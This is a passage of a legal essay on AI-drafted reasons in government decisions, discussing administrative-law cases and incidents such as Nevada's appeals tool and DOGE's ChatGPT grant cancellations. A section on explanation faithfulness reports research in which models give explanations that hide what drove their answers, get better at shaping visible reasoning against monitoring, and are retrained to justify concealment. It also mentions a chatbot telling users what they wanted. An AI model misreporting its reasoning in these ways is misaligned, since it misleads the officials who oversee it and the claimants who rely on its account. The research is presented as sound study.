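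The opposing view is more convincing about explaining and correcting decisions, but it does not show that ministers must understand AI systems themselves. They need officials who do. A minister can resign without knowing how a system works, but can explain an AI-assisted decision only if someone in the department can reconstruct the reasons for it. Correcting the decision also requires someone with the power to change or stop the system. The convention works much as it did before in departments that have such people, but in those that do not, the minister's responsibility is largely a formality, even though the rules are the same.

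Australia's response to Robodebt suggests one way to protect the convention. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that proposals of this kind should go to Cabinet with a written opinion from an independent lawyer. The Royal Commission had made similar recommendations, which the prime minister's department says the government has implemented. Departments could similarly attach a page to AI-drafted advice, identifying which parts a model wrote, which options officials rejected and why, and who can answer questions about the reasoning without consulting the model. If nobody can sign that page, the minister will at least know before making the decision.

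## Whether text written by a language model can count as an official's reasons

Most people who deal with a government department get a letter about its decision rather than an explanation from a minister. Officials often have a legal *duty to give reasons*, which means the letter must state the grounds for the decision. A language model can now write that letter in a few seconds.

### What reasons are for

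The duty to give reasons has three purposes. It helps the person affected to contest the decision. If Ana Reed learns that the department refused her housing benefit because of a savings account, she can send bank statements to prove that the account doesn't exist, whereas if she were told only "you do not qualify", she would have to guess what to dispute. The duty also helps courts, which cannot easily tell whether a decision was lawful if they know only the outcome. And it disciplines officials, who may find that they can't justify refusing a claim when they have to write out their reasons.

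Reed can use a clear letter to contest a decision, and a judge can use it to review the decision, whether an official or a language model wrote the letter. But writing the reasons disciplines the official, and a language model takes over that work. Much of the disagreement about AI-written reasons is over how much to value that discipline.

### What courts require

English law does not generally require officials to give reasons for their decisions, but many statutes require reasons for particular decisions, and courts require them where fairness demands. The leading case, *Doody* (1993), concerned four men serving mandatory life sentences. After judges had advised him, the home secretary set the minimum time each man would spend in prison as punishment, but he did not tell the men how he had reached the figure. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that he had to tell them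 what the judges had advised and, if he had departed from that advice, why. Without this information, the men could not tell whether he had made a mistake.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's own institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. The Court of Justice expects the reasons to be clear enough for the people affected to understand and for judges to review, though they can be brief when a decision follows established practice. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, which appeared while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, concludes that this duty is a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI, but that it leaves several matters unclear, which neither data protection law nor the draft Act settled. National authorities also have their own rules, and Germany's generally require a written decision to include the main factual and legal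 grounds.

In the United States, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) established that a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself relied on. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The commission relied on earlier court rulings that did not support this, and the Supreme Court refused to consider a better argument that its lawyers produced later. The commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result on grounds it properly explained, and won in 1947. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must also connect the facts it found to the choice it made. The government had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it doubted that people would use the belts, but it had not explained why it didn't require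 airbags instead.

Canada's leading case is *Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov, the Toronto-born son of two Russian spies, went to court after an official cancelled his citizenship. The Supreme Court restored it and explained how judges should review such decisions. They should look for reasoning that is coherent, fits the law and the facts, and responds to the main arguments. They should expect more when the consequences for someone are severe. They may not uphold a badly reasoned decision by supplying better reasons themselves.

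None of these courts expected the decision-maker to write every word. Officials have long signed letters drafted by colleagues or assembled from standard paragraphs. But the reasons must be the grounds on which the responsible person or body acted.

### Reasons that arrive late

That requirement explains why courts distrust *post hoc reasons*, which are written after the decision they are meant to explain. In the English case *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council refused to house a family who said relatives had harassed them in Greece. The council wrote that it refused because its officer was not satisfied the harassment had happened. When the family sued, the officer swore that he had believed them but thought they could reasonably have stayed in their home anyway. The Court of Appeal cancelled the decision. It held that an official may clarify reasons after a challenge but should not normally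 replace them.

The EU's courts do not normally let an institution supply missing reasons for a decision during a lawsuit. German law, by contrast, lets an authority add them until the last court that examines the facts has finished. In the United States, under the *Chenery* rule, an agency that wants to rely on new reasons must go back and decide again.

An official can also give a reason on time that is not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US commerce secretary said he wanted to ask about citizenship in the national census to help enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and then looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the explanation seemed contrived.

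Judges could spot the problem in *Ermakov* because they had a letter and a sworn statement with different dates. Language models make such problems harder to spot. Suppose a caseworker refuses a claim on instinct, then asks a model for grounds before posting the decision letter. The reasons are post hoc, but they reach the claimant in the first letter, so a court would have no second version to compare them with.

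### When the official decides and the model drafts

Using a language model to write an official's reasons is easiest to defend when the official has already decided the case herself. For example, a caseworker reads a claim, finds that the claimant has £20,000 in savings when the limit is £16,000, checks whether any exception applies, and refuses the claim. She then types those points into a language model, which turns them into a letter.

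Reasons written this way still serve all three purposes. The claimant gets a plainer letter than a tired official might have written, perhaps in a language he reads more easily. A court gets the grounds on which the caseworker acted, provided she removes anything the model added. The caseworker also has to work out her grounds before typing them.

If the caseworker instead types "write a refusal letter for this claim" and attaches the file, the model has to find the grounds, and she learns from the draft why she is refusing. She would have had a much better chance of noticing any good reason to approve the claim if she had written her own notes. The letter might still be identical to one based on her notes, in which case the claimant would be no worse off.

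In *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, a 2026 post on his blog Administrative Law Matters, the Canadian legal scholar Paul Daly argues that tools such as ChatGPT and Claude could help tribunals produce reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than their members could write alone. He describes himself as "increasingly bullish" about AI in public administration, but warns that a lazy decision-maker might let the model make the decision.

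*Vavilov* lends his argument some support. A tribunal member with a heavy caseload can easily miss one of an applicant's arguments, and a court may cancel the decision as a result. A model could compare the member's draft with the applicant's submissions and list any arguments it leaves unanswered. This adds to the discipline of writing because the member has to go back and think about the missing argument. The benefit disappears if the model also writes the reply and the member pastes it in.

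An official who starts from a complete draft can still meet the duty, but under stricter conditions. She must examine the evidence as well as the draft, and she must be free to change the outcome, not just the wording. She must also hold every ground given in the final letter, so she has to delete any paragraph that played no part in her decision, however persuasive it is. This last condition may be the hardest to meet, because few people want to weaken a letter they may have to defend.

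Whether the text can count as an official's reasons also depends on the tool's design. Some systems let the model choose the outcome and write the explanation together. In others, an official or another program settles the outcome first, and the model is instructed to explain it. The second design is safer only if the model receives the grounds along with the outcome, because a model given only "refuse" has to make up a justification.

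### Five minutes in Nevada

Nevada planned to have a model suggest the outcome of unemployment appeals as well as the wording. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes the plan, in which a Google cloud service analyses hearing transcripts and evidence and recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. The referee who rules on the appeal reviews the recommendation, then either signs and issues the decision or revises it, in which case the department investigates the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

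An hour of testimony is roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. A referee who ran the hearing might remember enough to judge the draft quickly, but five minutes leaves no time to check a disputed point against the transcript. Investigating disagreements is a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it could also discourage referees from disagreeing, as the extra paperwork for overrides might in Allegheny County.

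Claimants would probably get readable decisions, and sooner, which matters to someone with no income, but they could have more trouble in court. Pasquale quotes press coverage in which experts warned that Nevada's district courts cannot substitute their own judgement for the referee's. If the referee signs a draft that includes an admission the claimant never made, the mistake becomes a finding of fact. The court could set aside a finding that nothing in the record supports, but only if somebody notices it. Pasquale mentions that staff of two US federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

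Pasquale's main objection is that the duty to think about a case belongs to the official and nobody else can perform it. This objection would apply even if the drafts contained no errors. Defenders of the Nevada tool could compare it to a law clerk who writes memos for a judge. Pasquale replies that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, while a model only predicts the next token. He adds that the comparison may not matter, because the law sometimes requires officials to consider the material themselves, whoever summarises it for them.

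The point about tokens is the weaker one because it concerns how a model produces text rather than how good the text is. A model can produce sound legal analysis one token at a time. Pasquale is right that a model has never gone without wages, but the same is true of some referees.

Australian case law supports the point about consideration. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to consider representations about a proposed bridge before deciding whether to protect a site sacred to Aboriginal women. He relied on a summary of some of them. Justice Kiefel held that a "mere summary of them cannot suffice", because the minister would then be considering somebody else's view of what people had told him. In *Carrascalao* (2017), an Australian court ruled against an immigration minister who had spent at most 43 minutes on two cases with more than 700 pages of material in total.

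These rulings depend on what a particular statute requires of a particular person, so they do not ban summaries everywhere. Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every appendix and that some decisions need little explanation, such as a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light. He finds less help in American law, which focuses on whether the agency explained itself. He suggests that the Supreme Court's word "articulate" in *State Farm* implies thought, but one word is weak evidence, and agency heads routinely sign explanations that large teams have written.

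It is also hard to prove that an official did not think. Pasquale quotes the law professor Adam Samaha, who has considered "thoughtfulness audits" but doubts that anyone could define rubber-stamping precisely enough to detect it. Nevada could avoid this problem by planting errors in the drafts and counting how many the referees catch, which matters more than what they were thinking. Asking referees to note a likely result before they open the draft would also restore some of the discipline of writing a decision themselves.

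### A letter about somebody else's score

A department could also use one system to score a claim and a language model to write the reasons for the score. Pasquale and Malgieri, in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, consider how this might work for disability benefits. Software adds or subtracts points for words and phrases in the application, based on how past claims turned out. An applicant might lose 50 points because a medical record mentions walking, and regain some because it also mentions a walking frame. With enough such rules, nobody can explain in ordinary language why the total is what it is. A language model trained on past decisions can then write an opinion like one an official would have written about a similar case.

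Reed's refusal shows why this fails. Suppose her score of 84 decided the claim, that the score came mainly from her having moved three times, and that the language model could not see how it was calculated. The model writes that her savings are too high, because many refusal letters give that ground. Reed proves that she has no savings, but the department runs her claim again, it scores 84 again, and she is still refused. A judge who examined the savings ground would be reviewing something that had no effect on the decision, and no official ever had to think of a reason.

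The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a private version of this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, how it had assessed her. The court ruled that data protection law entitles people in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that the agency might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

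The words "actually applied" rule out a letter that merely sounds right. But the judgment also suggests a proper use for a language model. The department could run Reed's claim through the scoring tool again with one move instead of three. If the score fell from 84 to 66, the model could state that result in plain English, and anyone with access to the tool could repeat the test.

Even a true account of the score might not justify the refusal. Parliament set a limit on savings and made no rule about moving house. "We refused your claim because you have moved three times" would be an honest explanation of an unlawful decision. A high score can be a reason to look at a file more carefully, but an official would still need a lawful ground for refusing the claim.

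Pasquale and Malgieri suggest using scores only to speed up help for people with strong claims, outside the ordinary process and without written reasons. They cite figures showing that, of about a million Americans who applied for disability insurance in a single year, 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people waited longer than they should have. Some applicants die while they wait. A scoring system that could approve claims but never refuse them would do much less harm than one that could do both, since people rarely need to contest an award. Auditors would still want to know whether the awards were correct, and applicants the system did not select might ask why they were still waiting.

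### Whether a model's explanation is true

Another option is to ask the model why it recommended a refusal. Its answer is useful as a reason only if it is a *faithful explanation*, one that describes what actually produced the output. Researchers have tested for several years whether models' explanations are faithful, mostly by adding something to exam-style questions that sways the model's answer and then checking whether the explanation mentions it.

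In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for the next question, even when A was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. That year Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short a model's written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it. On some tasks the final answer rarely changed, which suggests that the written reasoning was not producing the answer.

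In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the calculations inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of refusal letters could produce convincing grounds for a refusal even if it had reached the decision differently.

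In the other study, researchers hid hints in questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and those from DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an official should not take a detailed explanation as a sign of honesty.

Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

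A department's supplier can also change the justifications a model produces. Nguyen and colleagues further trained three fairly small models on advice that broke ordinary rules of fairness. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as ones in which a digital assistant discovers that its user is hiding a financial secret from a partner. The retrained models' answers stopped giving safety as a reason and began to justify concealment by self-interest, sometimes in the vocabulary of safety, such as "setting boundaries". Standing instructions could bring out or suppress this behaviour.

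None of these experiments involved a benefits claim, so they do not show how often an official letter would be unfaithful. They do give a department good reason not to treat a model's account of itself as a record of what happened. The risk also depends on what the official has done. A caseworker who worked out her own grounds can compare the letter with her notes, so it doesn't matter whether the model understands its own workings. If she accepted a recommendation and never formed a view, she has only the model's explanation to rely on.

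### Whether people do any better

People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the stockings' quality, and nobody mentioned the position. A caseworker who refuses a claim because she is hungry or dislikes the claimant's tone may sincerely believe that the evidence was thin.

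Some legal scholars conclude that AI needs no special standard. Courts ask for a legal justification that connects the facts of the case to the rule. They have never asked for a complete account of what caused a decision, which for a human official would include her upbringing and the state of her brain. If the decision letter gives a legal justification and the person affected can challenge it, the existing duty to give reasons protects them equally well whether a colleague or a machine wrote the draft. A lower standard for AI would be unfair to claimants, and a higher one might delay tools that could speed up their decisions. Nguyen and colleagues make a related argument about audits. They accept that a model's rationale may be post hoc, but argue that a forum judges the account it receives and not the hidden process behind it.

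This is right about the *content* of reasons. Reed does not need a description of anyone's neurons or of a network's weights. But courts do care whether the stated grounds were the real ones, as the cases of the officer in *Ermakov* and the US commerce secretary show. An official who refuses a claim because of savings can also do things with that reason that a model's output cannot do for her. She can answer follow-up questions, on oath if necessary, be embarrassed when she approves an identical claim next month, and change her mind if she suspects her reason was an excuse. Those checks are imperfect, but they depend on her having had a reason in the first place.

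A model that tends to give the savings ground because it is common will also do so in every office that uses it, while one caseworker's habit of rationalising affects only her own files.

One proposal, the "administrative Turing test", would allow AI-assisted decisions only if people could not readily tell them from purely human ones. This would catch clumsy or vague drafting, but it would not have caught Reed's letter, which is false but looks like a competent official's work. A department would learn more by checking whether the grounds stated in a sample of letters appear in the original files.

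### Three decisions with missing sources

Courts in Canada and the UK ruled in 2026 on decisions that relied on sources nobody could find.

The clearest use of AI was in a private arbitration in Quebec, where an arbitrator had dismissed a claim worth millions of dollars against a public healthcare body. On 22 April the Quebec Superior Court cancelled the award because AI had generated significant parts of it. The arbitrator had cited court decisions and academic articles that did not exist and, according to Administrative Law Matters, had relied on no others. Justice Sheehan accepted that decision-makers may get help with drafting from clerks and colleagues, as long as they make the decision themselves. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads the ruling as allowing AI to help with research, structure and drafting, but not to take over the legal analysis. The court added that an award might stand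 if the errors were peripheral.

The court thought the parties were entitled to this arbitrator's judgement because they had chosen him. People claiming benefits don't choose the official who handles their claim, so the ruling does not apply directly to government. But a statute that gives a power to a particular official creates much the same expectation that the official will use their own judgement.

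In the British case, a Moroccan woman sought asylum with her child. She said she had escaped a forced child marriage and years of abuse, and that her husband would kill her if she went back. According to The Law Platform, the Home Office's refusal letter relied on an official policy note from July 2021 as evidence that Morocco offered women like her enough protection. Neither the Upper Tribunal judge nor the Home Office's own country policy team could find the note, and the judge concluded that it appeared never to have existed. He wrote that the references to it bore "hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", which would be "an extremely serious failing" if AI was the cause.

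The department later produced a different, unpublished note, which listed widespread child marriage among continuing concerns and did not describe the country as generally safe for women like her. This was worse than a wrong reference because the woman had been arguing against a document she could not read, while the one that did exist partly supported her. Her appeal was continuing in July 2026, and a Home Office spokesperson did not directly address the judge's remarks about AI.

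Nobody has established which tool, if any, produced the false reference. The Home Office gives asylum staff two AI tools, one that summarises interviews and one that answers questions about country policy. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had to remove 9% of the interview summaries in its pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Once the tool was in general use, experts checked 0.3% of the summaries from April to July 2026, and nobody checked the quality of the policy tool's text. The group campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, but it drew these findings from ministers' answers, letters and freedom of information responses. A caseworker who copies from the policy tool without opening the source could easily give a reason that no document supports.

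The third decision probably did not involve AI. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board stripped a man of his refugee status in 2024 because of a harassment conviction in Hungary, which he said the police had invented. The board quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts "consistently held" criminal harassment to be a serious crime, but no such quotation exists. Justice Grant sent the case back on 3 November 2026, in *Horvath v. Canada*, because the quotation seemed to settle the central question. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that nobody raised AI in court. The man's lawyer attributed the mistake to carelessness, and the board tells its members not to use AI in their decisions.

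*Horvath* is good evidence that existing standards suffice. Grant would have overlooked a missing reference to a real case, just as the Quebec court might have overlooked a peripheral error, but he could not overlook an invented answer to the question the board had to decide. He did not need to know where the quotation came from, because that test works equally well for errors made by a careless person or a hallucinating model.

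But it works only because anyone can look up a citation. If the Quebec arbitrator's model had cited real cases, the parties might never have learned of its role in the analysis. Daly reads the judgment as a guide for future courts. Judges normally respect the secrecy of a tribunal's deliberations, but false citations or other signs of AI use could justify asking the decision-maker how they used it and what prompts they typed. He also suggests that tribunals ban generative AI or provide internal systems that mark AI-generated text.

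Courts may get fewer such clues as models make fewer mistakes. If an arbitrator lets a more accurate model decide the whole case, the losing side will find no invented article. Officials who do their own reasoning can protect themselves by saving the notes they gave the model. In the savings case, a dated one-line note of the £20,000 and the £16,000 limit would show that the caseworker had her reason before the model wrote it down.

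## How courts review decisions made with AI

Someone who knows the reasons for a decision can ask a court to examine it. In this process, called *judicial review*, a judge could cancel the department's refusal to give Ana Reed housing benefit if the department had reached it unlawfully, but would not normally decide whether she deserves the benefit.

In his 2025 lecture, Sales considered how each traditional ground of judicial review in the UK might apply to automated decisions. He concluded that the grounds would still work but courts would have to adapt them. English courts have decided very few such cases, so his views are mostly predictions, though he may one day have to rule on such cases himself.

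### Officials who never make exceptions

Many laws give officials discretion, or a choice about what to do. An official who applies a rule to everyone and refuses to consider exceptions *fetters* that discretion, which is unlawful. In *British Oxygen* (1971), the government gave companies grants towards new equipment but would not pay for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords let the policy stand because a department may have a rule as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

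Suppose the law lets Reed's department waive the savings limit in cases of hardship, but the department's AI tool recommends refusing everyone above the limit and caseworkers always agree. A claimant in hardship could argue that nobody considered a waiver. Records showing that staff granted no waivers in 4,000 cases would support the argument, although the department might reply that none of those claimants qualified. If the law sets a fixed limit with no waiver, the department has no discretion to fetter, so this ground fails.

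Officials must also avoid letting someone else dictate their decisions. In *Lavender* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister agreed. The court cancelled the decision because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. Similarly, if a department lets caseworkers approve a claim only when an AI system scores it below 80, the score in effect determines the outcome of every claim at 80 or above.

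Sales thinks it may be unlawful to use a system to exercise discretion without any oversight from the official to whom Parliament gave that discretion. He is more comfortable with AI that flags cases for a person to review. He suggests that an official could lawfully rely on a recommendation if she had exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and had considered all the relevant data. A signature in the file does not prove that she met these conditions.

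He also sees a case for automation. Courts increasingly value consistency, and people sometimes have a right to have a department follow its published policy. Software may apply that policy more reliably than hundreds of caseworkers. He doubts that AI is currently suited to judgements such as whether someone is "of good character". That doubt may not last, because a language model can already read a long letter about someone's circumstances and pick out possible grounds for an exception. But even with a better model, a decision would still be open to legal challenge if the official ignored the grounds it found.

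### What the decision was based on

The law requires officials to consider some things and forbids them to consider others, so the department could not refuse Reed simply for having moved three times. The department might reply that the caseworker used the score only to decide where to look. Sales suggests that judges ask whether the official considered how the system's inputs relate to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in practice, what it leaves out, and how certain anyone is about cause and effect. The last question could matter a lot to Reed. Claims from people who often move might contain more errors because the department kept writing to their old addresses, which would be a poor reason to suspect her.

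AI summaries create the opposite risk, that an official will miss something she had to consider. In the Australian case *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister approved a grant of land to Aboriginal claimants. A mining company had written to the government to correct a misunderstanding about where its uranium deposit lay, but officials left this out of the minister's briefing. The High Court ruled against him even though he knew nothing about the letters. If a language model left the only letter in Reed's favour out of its summary, a court might likewise rule against the department, even if the caseworker had read the summary carefully.

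Reed's best argument is probably that the savings account was invented. English courts can cancel a decision that rests on a plain mistake of fact, if the mistake made a difference and the claimant was not to blame for it. Her bank can confirm that the account does not exist, so the judge would not need to understand the language model.

Officials must also take reasonable steps to inform themselves, and Sales suggests that this could include examining a system for bias before using it. The Court of Appeal reached a similar result under equality law in *Bridges* (2020). South Wales Police had used live facial recognition in public places, and the manufacturer would not reveal its training data, which it considered commercially sensitive. The court ruled against the police because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that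 it was. A department therefore takes on a legal risk when it buys a system whose details the manufacturer keeps secret.

### Whether the right person considered it

In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), Australia's Federal Court considered how much of the work an official can leave to someone else. In 1994 Robert Tickner, the Aboriginal affairs minister, banned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years. Some of the evidence described beliefs that Aboriginal women said men must not know, and it came in envelopes marked for women only. To respect this, Tickner had a female adviser read it and relied partly on a summary. The court cancelled the ban, and Chief Justice Black described the consideration legally required of the minister as "an active intellectual process".

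Tickner's adviser had read the documents, but if a minister with the same duty relied on a language model's summary, there might be nobody in the department who had. Even a perfectly accurate summary would not make the decision lawful. English courts, however, generally accept a briefing that includes what matters.

American courts apply a looser rule than Australian courts when an agency making regulations has to consider public comments. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis quote a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach this duty. They admit that the rule's limits are unclear. It is still easier to apply than the Australian rule, because a judge can compare a summary with the comments. It would also allow an agency to use a model that summarised comments well.

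### Whether the procedure was fair

A fair procedure usually gives people a chance to answer the case against them, but Reed never had that chance. If the department had told her before the refusal that it believed she had a savings account, she could have denied it, and the caseworker would have had a reason to open the original file.

Serious decisions may require a hearing in person. Sales argues that a hearing has value beyond the information it produces, because the person experiences being listened to by another human being. He also objects that predictive systems treat past behaviour as the best guide to the future and so overlook people's ability to change. These are good reasons to keep human hearings for decisions such as whether to remove a child from a family, but they are weaker for routine payments. A claimant with no income might prefer a correct decision from a computer today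 to a sympathetic hearing in eight months, especially if she could still ask for a person to review it.

Secrecy can make a procedure unfair too. Houston's school district used a company's software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and the scores could count towards dismissal. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check the calculations. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their constitutional claim to go to trial, and the district then settled.

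Officials must also keep an open mind. Ascher and Lewis say American courts can disqualify someone with an "unalterably closed mind", though they know of no case in which anyone has met this standard. They suggest that AI might change this, because instructions could stop a model from producing objections to the result its user wants. But an official can also instruct a model to give arguments against her position. If she asks only for arguments in favour and reads nothing else, she has a closed mind herself, and her prompts may be unusually good evidence of it.

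### Irrational and arbitrary decisions

Finally, a British claimant can argue that a decision was *irrational*, meaning that no reasonable official could have made it. This is very hard to prove, but a challenge to an automated system succeeded on this ground in *Johnson* (2020). Universal Credit depends on how much people earn in each monthly period. When a payday fell on a weekend, some employers paid early, so the computer counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next. Danielle Johnson lost about £500 a year as a result. The government argued that the automated system was difficult to change, but the Court of Appeal held that refusing to fix such a specific and predictable problem was irrational. The judges could see the fault from a calendar and some payslips, whereas a flaw inside a neural network would have been much harder to identify.

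In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher and Lewis argue that language models are prone to these mistakes because they can invent facts, agree too readily with users or lose track of a long document. This argument will weaken as models improve. But courts have also long required agencies to explain and defend the mathematical models behind their rules. Ascher and Lewis argue that, by the same reasoning, an agency that uses a language model should have to explain why it chose that model, how it prompted the model, how it checked the results and why it trusts them, even if the model rarely makes mistakes.

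The Trump administration has considered using AI to make and repeal regulations on a huge scale. In 2025 the Washington Post obtained a proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body in the president's office whose job was to cut spending. According to Ascher and Lewis, the proposal aimed to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026 and save 93% of the working hours this would normally take. It allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or under 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

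They conclude that an agency that simply approved the model's choice in 12 minutes would have abandoned its duty to deliberate. That seems right for a rule supported by hundreds of pages of evidence, but less obvious for a proposal to delete a reference to a form that no longer exists. A challenger would usually do better to find a serious comment the agency had failed to answer than to argue about how long the approval took.

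The wave of repeals had not begun when Ascher and Lewis wrote, although the Department of Transportation was reportedly planning to use Google's Gemini to draft rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds". They accept that officials may do much more of the work than DOGE planned. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, said it would use AI to sort comments but keep people involved throughout.

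### The humanities grants

DOGE used a chatbot in cancelling humanities grants, and a court examined the results in detail. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had already awarded to scholars, museums and other bodies. Judge McMahon (2026) ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful.

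President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the endowment first rated its grants for their connection to DEI and related subjects. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before.

Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected to DEI. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

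ChatGPT said yes to a great deal:

- A whaling museum wanted to build a pavilion for a whale skeleton. Its plans for an "inclusive and impactful experience" counted as DEI.
- A foundation wanted to restore the oldest building in Albany, New York. This celebrated the culture of the Dutch colonial period.
- The Boston Symphony Orchestra wanted to preserve recordings of old concerts, which would share "valuable cultural heritage".
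- A historian was studying how the plastics industry had influenced city governments. ChatGPT summarised the project and added "#DEI".

The wording of the question probably caused much of the problem, although ChatGPT may also have guessed what its users wanted and supplied it, as McMahon suggested. Fox had asked whether each project related to diversity or inclusion "at all", and almost any project about people does in some way. He had also given ChatGPT no way to say that the connection was trivial.

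Fox put the answers into the spreadsheets used to decide which grants to cancel. The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know where the explanations had come from. He objected that some of them showed no connection to DEI, but told Fox, "it's your decision". DOGE rejected his advice, wrote the cancellation letters and typed McDonald's name at the bottom. It cancelled 1,057 of the grants because of their supposed connection to DEI and spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years.

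The government argued in court that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, but Judge McMahon concluded that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon observed that lawyers who file invented citations could also say "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT", and courts still punish them.

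The government lost on three grounds. It had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by cancelling grants because of the views it thought they expressed. It had also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that the judge found DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. Finally, DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress had given authority over the endowment's grants to its chair, and the decision was DOGE's even though McDonald's name was on the letters.

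The government appealed on 6 July 2026 but must comply with the ruling in the meantime, according to ACLS, the scholarly federation that brought one of the two lawsuits. An appeal court could still overturn some or all of the ruling.

### What the ruling leaves open

The judgment is a limited precedent on AI. DOGE would have lacked the power to cancel the grants even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application themselves. The government also admitted that it cancelled grants for promoting DEI, so it would have lost on the free speech ground even if ChatGPT had classified every grant accurately.

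McMahon did not decide whether it is arbitrary for an agency to adopt a chatbot's answers without checking them. The plaintiffs argued this under the Administrative Procedure Act, but recent Supreme Court orders made it doubtful that her court could hear such a claim about cancelled grants. She did not need to settle the matter because the plaintiffs had won on other grounds. Most ordinary challenges to AI-assisted decisions in the United States would depend on the arbitrariness argument.

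The prompts also made the motive unusually easy to prove. Ascher calls such a "smoking gun" extremely rare in constitutional cases. Suppose Fox had asked ChatGPT to score each project for scholarly merit, and it had given lower scores to studies of Black history because of some pattern in its training data. The effect might have been almost as bad, but an unequal effect is not usually enough to prove discrimination under the US Constitution. The plaintiffs would have had to show that an official intended it. The ruling stops officials from blaming a model for a goal they gave it, but it does not settle who is responsible for a bias that nobody asked for or noticed.

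### Finding out what happened

The plaintiffs knew about the prompts only because Judge McMahon forced the government to hand over its files. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or explained how anyone had chosen the grants. After the judge ordered a proper search, it produced about 3,700 more. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the government at first resisted searching DOGE's records, and that McDonald testified he had set his Signal messages to delete themselves after a few days. The judge wrote "Produce the documents now" on one request in February 2026.

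A British claimant would have had fewer ways to get this evidence. Courts hearing judicial reviews rarely order either side to disclose documents or let lawyers cross-examine witnesses, because most cases concern the law rather than disputed facts. They rely instead on the *duty of candour*, which requires the government to explain the relevant facts fully and honestly, even if this damages its case. This is cheaper and quicker, and it works well when officials know what happened and are willing to say so. But a government that tells a court that 27 documents are the whole record might also give it an incomplete explanation, and even honest officials may not know how their supplier's system works.

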